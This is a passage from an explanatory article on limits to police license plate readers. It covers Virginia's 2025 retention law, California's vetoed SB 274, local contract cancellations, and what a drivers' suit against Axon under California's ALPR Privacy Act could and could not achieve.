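Legislators can limit plate readers without waiting for a court to find them unconstitutional, as Virginia did in a law that took effect in July 2025. Norfolk police now generally keep reads for 21 days instead of 30 and share them only with agencies in Virginia. The Norfolk plaintiffs had not won any limits in court before the judge ruled.

In 2025, the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 274, by State Senator Sabrina Cervantes. It would have barred public agencies from keeping a read for more than 60 days unless it matched a hotlist, and provided for random audits by the state Department of Justice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, saying that police might not realize they needed a read until more than 60 days later, particularly in a cold case.

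The bill would have required a large change in Los Angeles, where police keep Axon reads for five years. It would have mattered less to the drivers' claim against Axon, because its retention limit applied to public agencies and would not have settled whether Axon, as their vendor, must publish a policy.

A law passed in 2026 would probably not decide the Axon case either. New California laws normally take effect the following January, and courts presume that they don't apply to earlier conduct. A new law could still affect an injunction, because a judge deciding what Axon must do in the future would look at the law in force at the time.

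City councils and county boards can act faster than the legislature because they control the contracts. Mountain View, Los Altos Hills and Santa Clara County have canceled plate reader contracts over concerns about abuse, according to the Institute for Justice. But San Diego's council voted 5 to 3 to keep its network, which costs $2 million a year. Privacy advocates had urged the city to turn it off while it was trying to close a budget gap.

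### What a suit against Axon could change

Axon supplies police departments across California, so one court order could affect many cities. If a judge finds that Axon is an operator, the company would have to publish a policy and meet the act's rules on security and access logs for all its California customers. A driver who sued the departments instead might have to bring a separate case in each city and deal with different contracts, cameras and retention periods.

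The possible damages also give lawyers a reason to take the case. The Institute for Justice and the ACLU can bring suits that seek $1 or no money because they are nonprofits. A private firm usually needs the prospect of a fee, which the ALPR Privacy Act provides.

The threat of damages could also lead Axon to agree to a settlement with changes that the act doesn't require, such as a shorter default retention period or regular checks for improper searches. But Axon could not promise that police would stop looking up drivers without a warrant, because the departments are not defendants and control their own searches.

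Even if the plaintiffs won completely, police could still use plate readers. The act allows it, and departments could keep their Axon cameras once the company complied. If Axon stopped selling plate readers in California, its customers could buy them from Flock, which already publishes a policy.
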